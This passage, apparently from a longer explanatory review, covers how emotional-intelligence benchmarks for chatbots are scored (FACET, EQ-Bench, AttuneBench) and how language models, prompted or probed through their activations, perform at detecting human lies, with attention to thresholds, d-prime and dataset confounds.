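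Three of the six models showed statistically significant differences: GPT-4o mini on doubt, Mistral on pleasure, and Llama 3.3 on anticipation and sensitivity. That is four significant results in 155 tests. Chance alone would produce about eight at the usual 5% threshold, so the experiment provides little evidence of bias in these models. It doesn't rule out bias either, because it compares totals. If a model called some men angrier than the matching women and other men calmer, those differences could cancel out in the totals.

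Herbert and colleagues also tried to remove the differences. Telling Mistral to disregard gender bias didn't clearly help. Showing it a matched pair of examples increased the number of emotions with significant differences from one to five. Fine-tuning on matched descriptions left no significant differences, but there had been only one before.

Asking people to rate whole conversations is slow and expensive, so researchers often use a model judge instead. Samuel Paech's EQ-Bench is a well-known example. The original 2023 version asks a model about the feelings of characters in short written dialogues. Its scores closely follow scores on general reasoning tests, as Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues point out in *AttuneBench* (2026), so it may mostly measure reasoning. In EQ-Bench 3, from 2025, the model takes part in role-plays lasting several turns, such as a relationship conflict or a workplace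 mediation, and a model judge assesses its performance. This tests whether the model can use what it infers about people as the situation changes, which a single question cannot do.

FACET's dialogue tasks show that a typical model judge is least reliable on naturalness, which means telling a warm reply from one that merely uses warm phrases. In these tasks, models reply to people in distress, and Gemini 2.5 Pro compares the replies in pairs. The results feed into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players based on whom they beat. To choose the judge, Lv and colleagues compared seven models' verdicts with those of three psychology experts, using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Gemini's kappa was between 0.66 and 0.77 on four qualities, including empathy and useful coping advice, but only 0.57 on naturalness. The other six candidates scored between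 0.33 and 0.43 on naturalness.

GPT-5 ranked second on the set-answer questions in both languages, but in dialogue it ranked last of nine models in Chinese and eighth in English. Kimi K2 ranked sixth on the English questions and first in English dialogue. Replies to one message show the difference in style. A woman wrote that she had cooked a candlelit anniversary dinner and her husband came home late without a gift, though he had reminded a colleague about the birthday of the colleague's wife. The reply from Doubao, a Chinese model, addressed that contrast and described her hurt. GPT-5's reply briefly acknowledged her feelings and then offered a structured set of options.

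GPT-5's low rank depends on the judge's instructions, which were written by psychologists and favour open questions over lists of advice. An English reply of more than 300 words also has to be clearly better to win. Gemini, the judge, doesn't seem to have favoured its own replies, since it came only third in Chinese and seventh in English. But the people in these scenarios are fictional, so nobody could ask them which reply they wanted, and some people in those situations would have preferred a list of options.

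### Answers from the person who had the feeling

AttuneBench, from May 2026, takes its answers from the people who had the conversations. Lubrano and colleagues recruited 11 adults in the United States, who held 200 conversations with chatbots on random topics such as debt, siblings or dating. Each had 5 to 11 exchanges. Participants rated their mood before and after on a standard list of 20 emotion words, and could tag any turn where their feelings changed.

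Participants then went back over every turn and answered yes-or-no questions about the chatbot's reply, such as whether it gave advice before asking anything. They also said whether they would have wanted it to. The chatbot used these preferences to write a second reply, and participants wrote a third, which could draw on the other two. Finally, they compared the three replies in pairs.

Eleven other models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, later read the conversations one turn at a time and tried to predict the participants' answers.

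| Measure | What the model predicts | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion F1 | Which emotion words the participant chose | 0.11 to 0.14 |
| Emotion VA | The same, with part marks for similar emotions | 0.23 to 0.28 |
| Observed behaviour | What the participant said the reply did | 83% to 86% |
| Preferred behaviour | What the participant wanted it to do | 77% to 83% |
| Pairwise accuracy | Which of two replies the participant preferred | 45% to 65% |
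| Kendall's tau | How the participant ranked all three replies | −0.14 to +0.34 |
| Composite | A weighted mix of several measures | 50.1 to 54.3 |

F1 combines the share of a model's guesses that are right with the share of the participant's words that the model finds:

F1 = 2 × (share of guesses right × share of words found) / (share of guesses right + share of words found)

Suppose Ruth tags "upset" and "nervous", and a model guesses "upset", "ashamed" and "afraid". One of its three guesses is right and it has found one of her two words, so its F1 is 0.4. The models scored much lower, from 0.11 to 0.14. Emotion VA is less strict because it gives credit for words that are similarly pleasant or unpleasant and similarly calm or agitated.

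The results for yes-or-no questions look much better, but they use plain accuracy rather than balanced accuracy, so a model can raise its score by always predicting that the person wants a suitable tone.

Predicting which replies participants prefer separates the models best. Claude Opus 4.7 was right 64.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kendall's tau measures how closely a model's ranking of the replies matches the participant's, from +1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Five of the eleven models had a negative average tau. Three of them, GPT-5.4, Qwen 2.5 72B and Grok 4, averaged about −0.13, so they tended to rank the replies against the participants' preferences. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged so close to zero that their rankings were practically unrelated to the participants'.

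This may be because participants liked the replies they had written themselves, while the models preferred more polished text. If so, a model could score well by recognising a human's writing without understanding what that person needed. Claude Opus 4.6, which came second on this task, was the only model that slightly preferred human-edited replies to its own drafts.

The composite hides most of these differences. It combines three averages:

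composite = 100 × (0.24 × emotion + 0.49 × judgements + 0.27 × whole conversation)

The emotion part averages the two emotion scores. The judgements part averages observed behaviour, preferred behaviour and pairwise accuracy. The last part covers the participant's final mood and opinion of the whole conversation. Lubrano and colleagues gave judgements the most weight, partly because the emotion scores barely distinguish the models. This weighting is a reasonable way to widen the gaps between models' scores, but it doesn't show that judgements matter most to users.

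Including pairwise accuracy in the composite affects the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 came first and Grok 4 last, 4.2 points apart, and pairwise accuracy accounts for almost three of those points. The published averages imply that without it, GPT-5.5, Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemini 3.1 Pro would all overtake Opus 4.6.

The small number of participants is a bigger weakness. Three of them supplied 128 of the 200 conversations, so the scores largely reflect how well models predict three people. An Opus model came first on pairwise accuracy for seven of the eleven participants, though, which suggests this result isn't due to one person's taste. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, was the chatbot in 119 of the conversations, and people may want different things from a better chatbot.

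Every model was worse at tracking the feelings of the five participants who reported a diagnosis, such as anxiety, depression or autism. The average emotion VA was 0.20 for them and 0.31 for the other six. Lubrano and colleagues suggest that the standard list of emotion words may suit these participants less well. But the small sample is an even bigger problem here, because one or two people who describe their moods unusually could also produce the gap.

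A score of 65% is hard to judge because people find the task difficult too. Three human annotators tried to predict the participants' answers in seven of the conversations, and their pairwise accuracy was 50%, 63% and 72%. One annotator had been the participant in one of the seven and, weeks later, matched only 60% of their own earlier preferences and about 80% of their yes-or-no answers. This is only one conversation, but it suggests that nobody could get close to 100%.

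In a smaller trial of 25 conversations, giving the models each participant's psychological profile and starting mood did not improve most models' overall performance. Opus 4.7 did get better at predicting preferences, reaching 69.5%, but the score for its draft replies, which were graded by Mistral Large, fell from 0.83 to 0.51. Lubrano and colleagues attribute the drop to the format of the output. If they are right, a model's score can fall sharply because of formatting even as its understanding of the user improves.

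### Whether these are separate skills

Two studies conclude that emotional intelligence in models is several skills rather than one. Lv and colleagues find that models perform differently on questions with set answers than in dialogue, and Lubrano and colleagues find that models' rankings change from one measure to the next. In the second study, Opus 4.7 was the best at predicting which reply participants preferred but the worst at predicting which behaviours they wanted. It also identified almost none of what had felt off in conversations that participants rated poorly, though a score that low may reflect how it filled in the form.

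Across all models and conversations, pairwise accuracy had a correlation of −0.10 with predicting preferred behaviour and −0.04 with emotion VA. These near-zero correlations are weaker evidence of no link than they seem, because each score comes from one short conversation and one person's inconsistent answers, and random error in the scores can hide a real link. But the models ranked similarly on pairwise accuracy whichever chatbot the participant had talked to, so at least this measure picks up something stable.

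Both studies suggest that developers shouldn't expect a model to give better replies just because it gets better at labelling feelings. They differ on some details. GPT-5 was near the bottom in FACET's dialogues, whereas AttuneBench's judge ranked the draft replies of its successor, GPT-5.5, third out of eleven. The newer model may be better, or the two judges may favour different kinds of reply.

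This seems to conflict with Tsvilodub and colleagues' finding that, among 48 open models, those that did better on theory of mind also tended to do better on pragmatics. The choice of models may be part of the reason. When a study includes both weak and strong models, the strong ones usually score higher on every test, so the scores rise together. AttuneBench and FACET mostly compare leading models, so differences in how developers trained them to talk to people can matter more than differences in general ability.

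## Experiments that ask models whether a person is lying

The most direct test of lie detection is to show a chatbot a statement and ask whether the person is lying, without training it for the task. In Markowitz and Hancock's early experiment, people and models made nearly 1,000 such judgements. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's Bard and a chatbot built on GPT-4, and the material included real and fake hotel reviews. People were right 50–53% of the time and called 59–64% of the statements true, while the models called 67–99% true. When nobody asked GPT-4 for a verdict, its responses showed no suspicion of deception.

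The models' range is so wide because the researchers used three prompts. One simply asked for a verdict, one raised the possibility of deception, and one gave the real share of lies, which was half. Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn’t Enough*, list the earlier models' results for each prompt:

| Prompt | Statements called true | Truths recognised | Lies recognised | Balanced accuracy |
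|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 99% | Almost 100% | 1% | 50% |
| Mentions possible deception | 97% | 99% | 5% | 52% |
| Says half are lies | 67% | 78% | 45% | 61% |

### What a prompt changes

The third prompt greatly raised the models' balanced accuracy, probably by making them more willing to say "lie" rather than better at spotting lies. A judge who calls a statement a lie only when their suspicion passes a very high threshold will almost never say "lie", and their balanced accuracy will stay close to 50% even if their suspicions are well founded.

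Signal detection theory, which psychologists also use to study perception, separates the threshold from the ability to tell lies from truths. It measures the ability with d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of lies called lies) − z(share of truths called lies)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. A d′ of 0 means the judge cannot tell lies from truths. A judge with a d′ of 1 can reach a balanced accuracy of 69% with a well-placed threshold.

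For the three prompts in the table, d′ is about 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. The first two values are rough because the models made so few accusations. Still, the three values suggest that the prompts mostly changed how readily the models accused someone of lying, and barely changed their ability to tell lies from truth.

Barkett and colleagues repeated the test with eight models, most of them newer. Each model judged 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, with each prompt. This time, not every model called nearly all the reviews true. With the neutral prompt, GPT-4.1 called 94.5% of them true, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet called 66.5% true and o3 only 57.5%.

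o3 was more accurate than GPT-4.1, at 67% to 54.5%. But GPT-4.1 labeled only 11 reviews fake, and ten of those were fake. Its d′ is about 1.0, against 0.9 for o3, so it may have been just as good at telling the reviews apart but had a much higher threshold for labeling one fake. The d′ estimate for GPT-4.1 is shaky because it rests on a single false positive, but the example shows that accuracy can mislead when two models have different thresholds.

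Barkett and colleagues interpret GPT-4.1's pattern as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. That label doesn't fit well, because the prompts gave no hint of what the user believed. A high threshold for calling a statement a lie is enough to explain the result.

Prompts can also affect a model's ability to detect deception. When the prompt mentioned deception, the share of reviews that Claude 3.7 Sonnet called true fell from 66.5% to 29%, and it rejected most of the genuine ones. Its accuracy fell from 69.5% to 59.5%, and its d′ from about 1.2 to 0.6. The same prompt raised o3's accuracy from 67% to 74.5%, although with 200 reviews this gain could be chance.

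Barkett and colleagues also compared reasoning models with ordinary ones from the same companies. On average, the reasoning models called 59% of reviews true and the ordinary ones 71%. However, DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, was more truth-biased than its ordinary model, V3, with all three prompts. Reasoning alone therefore can't explain the average difference, and other parts of each company's training may matter more. The reviews have been public since 2011, so any of these models may have seen them in training.

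### Why interrogations make models suspicious

Models can also be strongly biased in the opposite direction. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) report 12 studies in which Gemini 1.5 Flash made over 19,000 judgements of recorded people. They varied the length and type of conversation, whether the model received video or only sound, how much background it had, and the share of liars. They also told the model to play different characters, such as an FBI agent or an undergraduate.

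Gemini was most accurate when people described their feelings about friends, getting 57.7% of cases right and labeling 71.7% of the speakers truthful. In interviews about cheating, it labeled more than three-quarters of the people liars.

*Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025) reports that in one of the 12 studies, this suspicion led Gemini to recognise 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two figures, was 52.7%. A judge who ignored the recordings and said "lie" at random 83% of the time would do almost as well, recognising 83% of the lies and 17% of the truths, for a balanced accuracy of 50%.

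The result would be much worse where most people are honest. If 10 of 100 speakers were lying, Gemini would, at the same rates, catch about nine of the liars and recognise about 18 of the 90 honest speakers, but accuse the other 72 of lying. Its overall accuracy would be 26%.

People find one set of interviews relatively easy to judge and get more than 70% right. When Markowitz and Levine gave Gemini a realistic mix of honest and dishonest interviewees from this set, its accuracy was 15.9%. If a judge accuses nearly everyone, accuracy falls towards the share of people who are lying.

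The most likely reason for the flip is that the setting changes how probable a lie seems. Someone describing a friend has little obvious reason to lie, whereas an interviewer who asks about cheating already suspects something, and a guilty student has a motive to deny it. It is sensible to use such information, and people do too, but the model gives it too much weight and so reaches the same verdict on honest and false denials.

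The flip also occurs when models are given only text, so it can't be entirely due to models mistaking honest people's nervous looks and voices under questioning for guilt. In a 2026 experiment, Markowitz and Levine gave transcripts to four models, with instructions based on the psychologist Paul Ekman's theory that liars leak hidden emotions. The models judged 83% of hotel reviews to be true but only 25% of one set of cheating interviews, although 84% of the students interviewed were honest. Hesitant wording may still have counted against the students. The result also shows that the flip isn't limited to Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is now an old model.

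Personas made no meaningful difference to Gemini's accuracy or bias. When it played an FBI agent, it neither became more suspicious nor drew on its training data about interrogation. This finding rests on one superseded model, and newer ones may follow a role more closely. For now, there is little reason to think that telling a chatbot it is an expert lie detector makes it better at detecting lies.

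### Giving models a theory of lying

If a model lacks knowledge about deception, giving it that knowledge might help more than giving it a persona. The 2026 experiment tested this with seven theories. Markowitz and Levine asked each theory's developers, or scholars close to it, for its most important works. When they got no help, they chose the works themselves. They split the 50 texts into 5,808 passages. For each statement, software searched one theory's passages by keyword and by meaning, and put the six best matches into the prompt.

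GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash judged 700 statements drawn from hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court trials and two sets of interviews about cheating. Each model judged every statement under each theory, with and without the passages, for a total of 39,200 judgements.

Overall accuracy was about the same with the passages (54.5%) as without them (54.6%). The share of statements called true fell slightly with the passages, from 59.7% to 57.0%. On hotel reviews, the passages lowered accuracy for the two theories that had done best there, from 71% to 66% and from 72% to 66%.

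The models always received a summary of the theory's main principles, with or without the six passages. The experiment therefore shows that adding the passages to the summary did not help, but it did not test whether the summary is better than no theory at all.

The choice of theory strongly affected the models' bias toward judging statements true or false. Models using Levine's truth-default theory, which presumes honesty, called 88% of statements true. According to the verifiability approach, honest people offer details that someone could check, while liars avoid them. Models using this approach called only 32% true. A third theory, "details and complications", predicts that honest accounts will be richer and messier, and models using it called 47% true.

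The cheating interviews without an interactive transcript show what these shifts do to accuracy. Of the 112 students, 94 were honest. These are the results without retrieved passages:

| Theory in the instructions | Truths recognised | Lies recognised | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-default theory | 85% | 17% | 74% | 51% |
| Details and complications | 52% | 49% | 51% | 50% |
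| Verifiability approach | 24% | 75% | 32% | 50% |

Accuracy differs by 41 points between the first and last rows, but none of the three theories helped the models distinguish honest students from cheats. Truth-default theory scored well only because most of the students were honest, and the same imbalance inflates its overall result. Markowitz and Levine count it among the most accurate theories, at 57.9%, but its balanced accuracy over all 700 statements is 51%, compared with 60% for details and complications and 59% for the verifiability approach.

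The models did have some ability to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones, and it was similar whichever theory they used. With truth-default theory they recognised nearly all of the real reviews and 3.5% of the fakes, and with details and complications they recognised about 70% of each. d′ is about 1.0 in the first case and 1.1 in the second, although the second result looks far better, and it ranges from 0.9 to 1.3 across all seven theories. Markowitz and Levine similarly conclude that a theory gave the models a rule to use when they lacked evidence, rather than more evidence.

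Accuracy depended much more on what the models were judging. On opinions about friends, balanced accuracy was between 50% and 54% for every theory, with or without the passages. A speaker who pretends to like someone can say much the same things as a speaker who really likes them, so a transcript may contain almost no sign of the lie. A writer who invents a hotel stay has to make up details such as the room, the lobby and the breakfast, and perhaps does so in a recognisable way.

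Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate of the four models and also the most likely to judge that a person was telling the truth. Since 59% of the statements were true, that tendency may explain some of its lead. Developers have released stronger models since, and the 54.5% average includes the much older GPT-4o and Llama 3, so it doesn't measure what the best models can now do.

### Recordings and video

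A transcript leaves out the speaker's face and voice, so a model given video and sound might do better. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues), presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL in 2025, compared models that read text with models that process sound or video. It used 121 clips from court trials, 1,600 hotel reviews and 320 videos from the Miami University Deception Detection Database (MU3D), in which people describe someone they like or dislike. The text models were given up to ten labelled examples in the prompt, which does not change their weights, while the audio and video models were given none.

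| Model | Input | Trials | MU3D | Hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Text | 80% | 56% | 75% |
| Gemma 2 | Text | 72% | 55% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 | Text | 72% | 57% | 63% |
| MERaLiON-AudioLLM | Sound | 67% | 49% | – |
| Qwen2-VL | Video | 51% | 50% | – |
| Qwen2-VL | Video and text | 64% | 53% | – |

The video models scored close to chance when they had only the pictures. LLaVA-NeXT-Video scored exactly 50% on MU3D with an F1 of 33%, as it would if it gave every clip the same verdict. It described the woman in one courtroom clip as calm, with minimal hand gestures, but human annotators had recorded raised eyebrows, repeated nods and complex hand movements.

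One cause may be that the video models process too few frames from each recording. Qwen2-VL's developers trained it on two frames per second, and LLaVA-NeXT-Video's developers recommend 16 frames for a whole video, so a brief expression can fall between frames. These models have all been superseded, so the result is little evidence of what a current model could detect. More frames may still not help much if the visible signs of lying are as faint as psychologists have found.

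GPT-4o's 80% on the trials is the best result in the table, but the trial labels are unreliable. Miah and colleagues' dataset labels a clip deceptive if the trial ended in a guilty verdict, and truthful if it ended in an acquittal or the defendant was later exonerated. But a guilty defendant can make true statements, and a court can convict an innocent person. The text may also reveal the outcome, for example if an exonerated person talks about the case. *Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (2025) avoids uncertain labels by using the game Werewolf, where the rules and hidden roles determine whether a statement is true.

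The labelled examples helped with the hotel reviews partly because their labels hinted at the answer. GPT-4o scored 68% with randomly chosen examples and 75% when software picked the reviews most similar to the one being judged. For a fake review, about seven of the ten most similar examples were also fake, so a model could do fairly well by copying the most common label. That would work on this collection because its fakes resemble each other, but it might not work on reviews by other writers.

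Miah and colleagues also asked the models to explain their verdicts. The models often treated specific detail as a sign of honesty, and vagueness, hesitation or self-justification as signs of lying. These rules sometimes work. In a sample of 86 reviews where Llama 3.1 cited detail or the lack of it, 66 of its verdicts were right. On MU3D, however, it called 16 speakers deceptive for being vague, and 11 of them were telling the truth. One of the truthful speakers had said that friends stopped seeing somebody because of "that whole reason", without explaining it.

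Asking models for an explanation did not reliably improve their verdicts, and on the trials it made every model worse. In the main comparison, though, the models gave the verdict before the explanation, so it did not test whether careful reasoning before a decision helps. Miah and colleagues also tested reasoning first and found that it worked less well than explaining afterwards.

*DecepBench* (Braverman, Maganti and colleagues, 2025) reports better results on DOLOS, a collection of 1,675 game-show video clips lasting 2 to 19 seconds. Given only transcripts and no examples, GPT-4 judged 72.1% correctly and Gemini 1.5 75.3%. A system that Braverman and colleagues trained on words, sound and pictures reached 85.3%.

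Accuracy on game-show clips depends on how many of them are lies. In Box of Lies, another collection, 862 of 1,049 clips are deceptive, according to *DeceptionX* (2026), so a model could score 82% by always answering "lie". For DOLOS, Braverman and colleagues also report the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen truth. This measure does not depend on the threshold for answering "lie", and guessing gives 0.5. GPT-4 scored 0.74 and Gemini 1.5 scored 0.79, equivalent to a d′ of about 0.9 and 1.1, which is similar to the 2026 models' results on hotel reviews. However, the speakers are public figures, so the models may have been trained on text about some of the episodes.

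Braverman and colleagues attribute the chatbots' lower accuracy to the missing faces and voices, but their own results make this doubtful. A system trained only on the pictures scored 73.4%, and one trained only on the words scored 66.8%. Gemini scored higher than either from the words alone, without any training for the task. The system that scored 85.3% had more training and more kinds of input than the chatbots, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Gemini 1.5 can process video, so giving it the clips would have been a fairer test of what video adds.

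## Classifiers trained on true and false statements

Researchers train a classifier on statements marked true or false, and an algorithm finds features of the wording that go with each label. A prompted chatbot instead judges statements using whatever it picked up about lying during its general training. Researchers have built thousands of classifiers over 25 years, so there is far more evidence about them than about chatbots.

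### How a classifier learns

*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* describes the usual method. Researchers collect labelled statements, convert each into a list of numbers, train a program on the lists, and use it to label new statements. The numbers can be simple counts, such as how often a writer says "I" or names a place. They can also be an embedding, a long list that a language model produces for each text. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings.

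Logistic regression is one of the simplest classifiers. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

probability of a lie = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

The x values describe the statement, the w values are the weights, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the weights and the constant until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. If the fake reviews in a collection mention "luxury" more often than the real ones, that word gets a positive weight. This happens whether liars favour the word or the fakes came from people with a different style.

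Researchers can also fine-tune a language model such as BERT on the labelled statements, so they don't have to choose the features themselves. Many test a classifier with cross-validation. They split the collection into, say, five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. Of the 6,136 models that Loconte and colleagues catalogued, 47% were tested with cross-validation and 26% on a single held-back part. Only 24% were tested on a different collection, which is a stricter test.

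### An average of 74% and a possible ceiling

Loconte and colleagues reviewed 289 reports and pooled results from the 3,653 models for which they had enough information, tested on 97 datasets. Average accuracy was 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%), calculated as if there were equal numbers of truths and lies, so guessing gives 50%. This corresponds to a d′ of about 1.3, compared with about 0.2 for the average person in Bond and DePaulo's data.

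They then compared this average with earlier estimates for other ways of detecting lies from words:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Software that counts a single kind of cue | 55% |
| Looking for details that someone could check | 60% |
| Several cues, combined effectively | up to 68% |
| People scoring statements against a list of criteria | 70% |
| Interviews designed to make lying mentally harder | 71% |
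| Trained classifiers | 74% |

Because unrelated methods all seem to level off at about the same point, Loconte and colleagues argue that there is a ceiling of 70–75%. They also found that more advanced programs have barely raised accuracy. The next table shows how much accuracy changed with the researchers' choices, after adjusting for the other choices:

| Choice | Compared with | Difference in points |
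|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned transformers, such as BERT | Simpler statistical models | +3.5 |
| Large language models, mostly prompted | Simpler statistical models | −1.2 |
| Embeddings | Counts of linguistic features | +1.5 |
| Word frequencies | Counts of linguistic features | +3.1 |
| Online experiments | Offline experiments | +18.5 |
| Testing on a different dataset | Cross-validation | −4.7 |

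Word frequencies, an old technique that ignores word order, did at least as well as embeddings. The result for large language models comes from only 12 reports and mostly reflects models not trained for the task, so it compares prompting with training more than large models with small ones. The literature search ran to the end of 2025, or to March 2025 in one database, so models from 2026 are missing.

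The matching numbers are weaker evidence for a ceiling than they appear. Researchers have often tested the manual methods on small samples and on the same statements they used to develop the scoring, which inflates accuracy. If the true figure for those methods is lower, part of the agreement is a coincidence. The 74.4% is also an average over every reported model, including those that worked badly, and results vary enormously between studies. A ceiling limits the best results, so a stronger test would be whether well-designed studies, with checkable labels and new test material, also stop at 75%.

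Loconte and colleagues expect the ceiling to hold under the field's current research conventions, but they don't claim that words can never reveal more. A newer result is consistent with their view. *DeceptionX*, a model trained in 2026 to judge recordings and explain its verdicts, scored 70.1% on the DOLOS game-show clips. Braverman and colleagues reported a higher score, 75.3%, for Gemini 1.5 reading the transcripts without extra training, although the two tests may have used different clips.

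An uneven mix of truths and lies is a practical problem for classifiers, even accurate ones. When 90% of the statements in a dataset belonged to one class, the average classifier got about 84% right, while always giving the more common label would have got 90% right.

### What the labels teach

Accuracy depends more on the dataset than on the program. After Loconte and colleagues accounted for differences in method, 87% of the remaining variation in accuracy was between datasets. Some datasets may contain more obvious lies, but others contain cues unrelated to lying that reveal which statements are false.

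The most popular collection, used in 74 of the 289 reports, has this problem. Travellers wrote its genuine hotel reviews on TripAdvisor, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online job site, wrote the fakes. A classifier can therefore score well by distinguishing travellers from paid writers. The same weakness may partly explain why chatbots did better on hotel reviews than on most other material.

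In another 75 reports, researchers inferred who was lying, sometimes by asking annotators to guess. Since people are poor at spotting lies, a classifier trained on their guesses mostly learns what people find suspicious. Loconte and colleagues estimate that accuracy is 5 points lower with labels inferred from plausible evidence, such as court decisions, than with verifiable labels. For labels inferred from weaker evidence, their statistical model predicts an accuracy of 13%, far below chance. They warn that this number is unreliable, because nearly all such labels come from text collected online and the analysis can't separate the effect of weak labels from the effect of online text. Similar overlaps could distort smaller differences, such as the −1.2 points for large language models.

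Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, tried to remove the clues that give away which texts are deceptive. They asked people to argue for a given claim and report their own beliefs. An argument counted as deceptive if it went against the writer's belief, whether or not the claim was true. Someone who thinks the Sun circles the Earth, but argues the opposite to seem well informed, is deceiving readers with a true statement. In two of the three collections, participants stated their beliefs both before and after writing, because arguing for a claim can change a person's mind.

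The usual verbal signs of lying were almost unrelated to deception in these arguments. Simple classifiers, fine-tuned models and prompted chatbots all performed close to chance, although some had done well on older collections. The chatbots, including larger models, called most arguments truthful. Asking them to reason step by step biased them toward calling arguments deceptive instead. In their explanations, the chatbots often treated factual correctness as a sign of honesty, even though a liar can argue for something true.

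Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that earlier successes came largely from quirks in how researchers collected the data. Their results support this but don't prove that text contains no signs of lying. Debate arguments may be unusually hard to judge, because honest and dishonest debaters have the same task, can use the same arguments, and don't have to invent events. Participants told to argue for a claim may also not feel that they are deceiving anyone.

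### Finding a signal in a model's activations

Prompted models also scored close to chance on statements about friends and enemies. But in August 2026, the blogger philosophybear showed that the transcripts in the MU3D collection contain a clear signal that those models had missed.

Each of the 80 speakers in MU3D chose one person they liked and one they disliked, then made four statements:

| | About someone they like | About someone they dislike |
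|---|---|---|
| Positive statement | True | Lie |
| Negative statement | Lie | True |

People who watched the videos judged 51.8% of the statements correctly. The blogger gave the transcripts to Ministral-3-8B, a small language model trained to predict text but not further trained as a chatbot. The blogger asked it no questions and recorded only its activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Averaging the activations from a middle layer over each transcript gave 4,096 numbers per statement.

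Two logistic regressions then learned to separate truths from lies, one for positive statements and one for negative ones. The blogger tested them only on speakers left out of training, so they could not succeed by recognising someone's style. The classifiers labelled 238 of 318 statements (74.8%) correctly.

In a forced-choice version, the regressions compared a true and a false statement by the same speaker, both positive or both negative. They picked the lie in 139 of 159 pairs, or 87.4%. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, a far larger model, judged the same kind of pairs by prompting and got 110 right, or 69.2%. The blogger also tried a regression on word frequencies, without any language model:

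| Method | Single statements | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on activations | 74.8% | 87.4% |
| Regression on word frequencies | 67.3% | 76.7% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, prompted | – | 69.2% |

The comparison with ChatGPT combines the effect of labelled examples with the effect of using a model's activations. The regressions were trained on about 140 labelled statements of the same kind, whereas ChatGPT had only its general knowledge. A program trained on labelled examples beat ChatGPT even when it only counted words, so the labels probably explain a good part of the gap. Using the small model's activations instead of word counts added 11 points, which suggests that the activations contain useful information about what a speaker feels. A model can contain such information without being able to use it when asked for a verdict.

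The topic also makes MU3D easier than most collections. Every speaker describes their feelings about a person, so the statements vary less in ways unrelated to lying. The blogger's word-frequency method got only 55% right on a different collection, in which people mixed lies into mostly true accounts.

### How much forced choice explains

The rise from 74.8% to 87.4% looks like a large improvement in lie detection, but forced choice is an easier task. Suppose a classifier gives every statement a suspicion score, and the scores for truths and lies form two bell curves of equal width. The curves' centres are d′ widths apart. If the threshold for saying "lie" is midway between them, then

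accuracy on single statements = Φ(d′ / 2)

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position on the bell curve into a share. An accuracy of 74.8% therefore gives d′ = 2 × z(0.748) = 1.34. The threshold does seem to have been neutral, because the regressions misjudged 40 of the 159 truths and 40 of the 159 lies.

In forced choice, the classifier picks whichever statement has the higher score. It is right when the lie's score minus the truth's score is above zero. This difference is d′ on average. It varies more than a single score, by a factor of √2, because both scores vary. So

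accuracy in forced choice = Φ(d′ / √2) = Φ(1.34 / 1.41) ≈ 83%

The forced-choice format alone should therefore raise accuracy by about 8 points, even with no improvement in the ability to tell lies from truths. The classifier that Pfründer and colleagues fine-tuned on recalled and imagined stories closely fits this rule. It labelled 78% of single stories correctly, which predicts 86% in forced choice. Its measured chance of rating a random lie as more suspicious than a random truth was also 86%.

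That leaves 4 to 5 points to explain for MU3D. One likely reason is that both statements in a pair come from the same speaker. If someone's way of talking always sounds a little suspicious, it raises both scores and cancels out in the comparison. A correlation of about 0.3 between the two scores would be enough to explain the whole difference. The difference is only seven pairs, so it could also be due to chance.

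By the same conversion, ChatGPT's 69.2% in forced choice is equivalent to about 64% on single statements. That is better than the 55–57% that older text models scored on MU3D in Miah and colleagues' experiment, but well below the regressions' 74.8%. The conversion also means that the regressions didn't exceed the supposed ceiling, because their result on single statements is almost the same as the average Loconte and colleagues found, and the higher numbers come from easier tasks.

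The blogger's highest score, 94.3%, required still more information. To judge a pair of positive statements, the method also used the same speaker's two negative statements, with labels showing which was the lie, and vice versa. An investigator might have such material if someone had checked a suspect's earlier statements. However, the extra labels could reveal the answer. If the negative statement about Bob is a lie, the speaker likes Bob, so the positive statement about him must be true. A program could therefore answer correctly by recognising that both statements are about Bob, without detecting any signs of lying.

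To check for this, the blogger tried to use the activations to match statements about the same person. This worked for 21 of 79 speakers, while guessing would work for about 26. The result makes the shortcut less likely, but the blogger still calls the 94.3% figure provisional.

### Hidden feelings or lies

If the regressions had found a general sign of lying, one trained on positive statements should also work on negative statements. It did significantly worse than chance. The blogger found that the activations put the four kinds of statement roughly in order of warmth:

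1. True positive statements
2. False positive statements
3. False negative statements
4. True negative statements

A regression trained on positive statements learns to associate less warmth with lying, because fake praise is less warm than real praise. The same rule fails on negative statements, because fake criticism is warmer than real criticism. philosophybear concludes that the method detects whether the speaker secretly likes or dislikes someone, and that it finds lies only because that feeling determines which statements are false.

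Ruth's thanks for the scarf fit this account. If her dislike makes "I love it" slightly less enthusiastic than usual, a program could detect the difference, especially if it also had examples of her real delight. The same program would not help check whether she was at home last Tuesday. Its task is closer to inferring emotion than to detecting lies in general.

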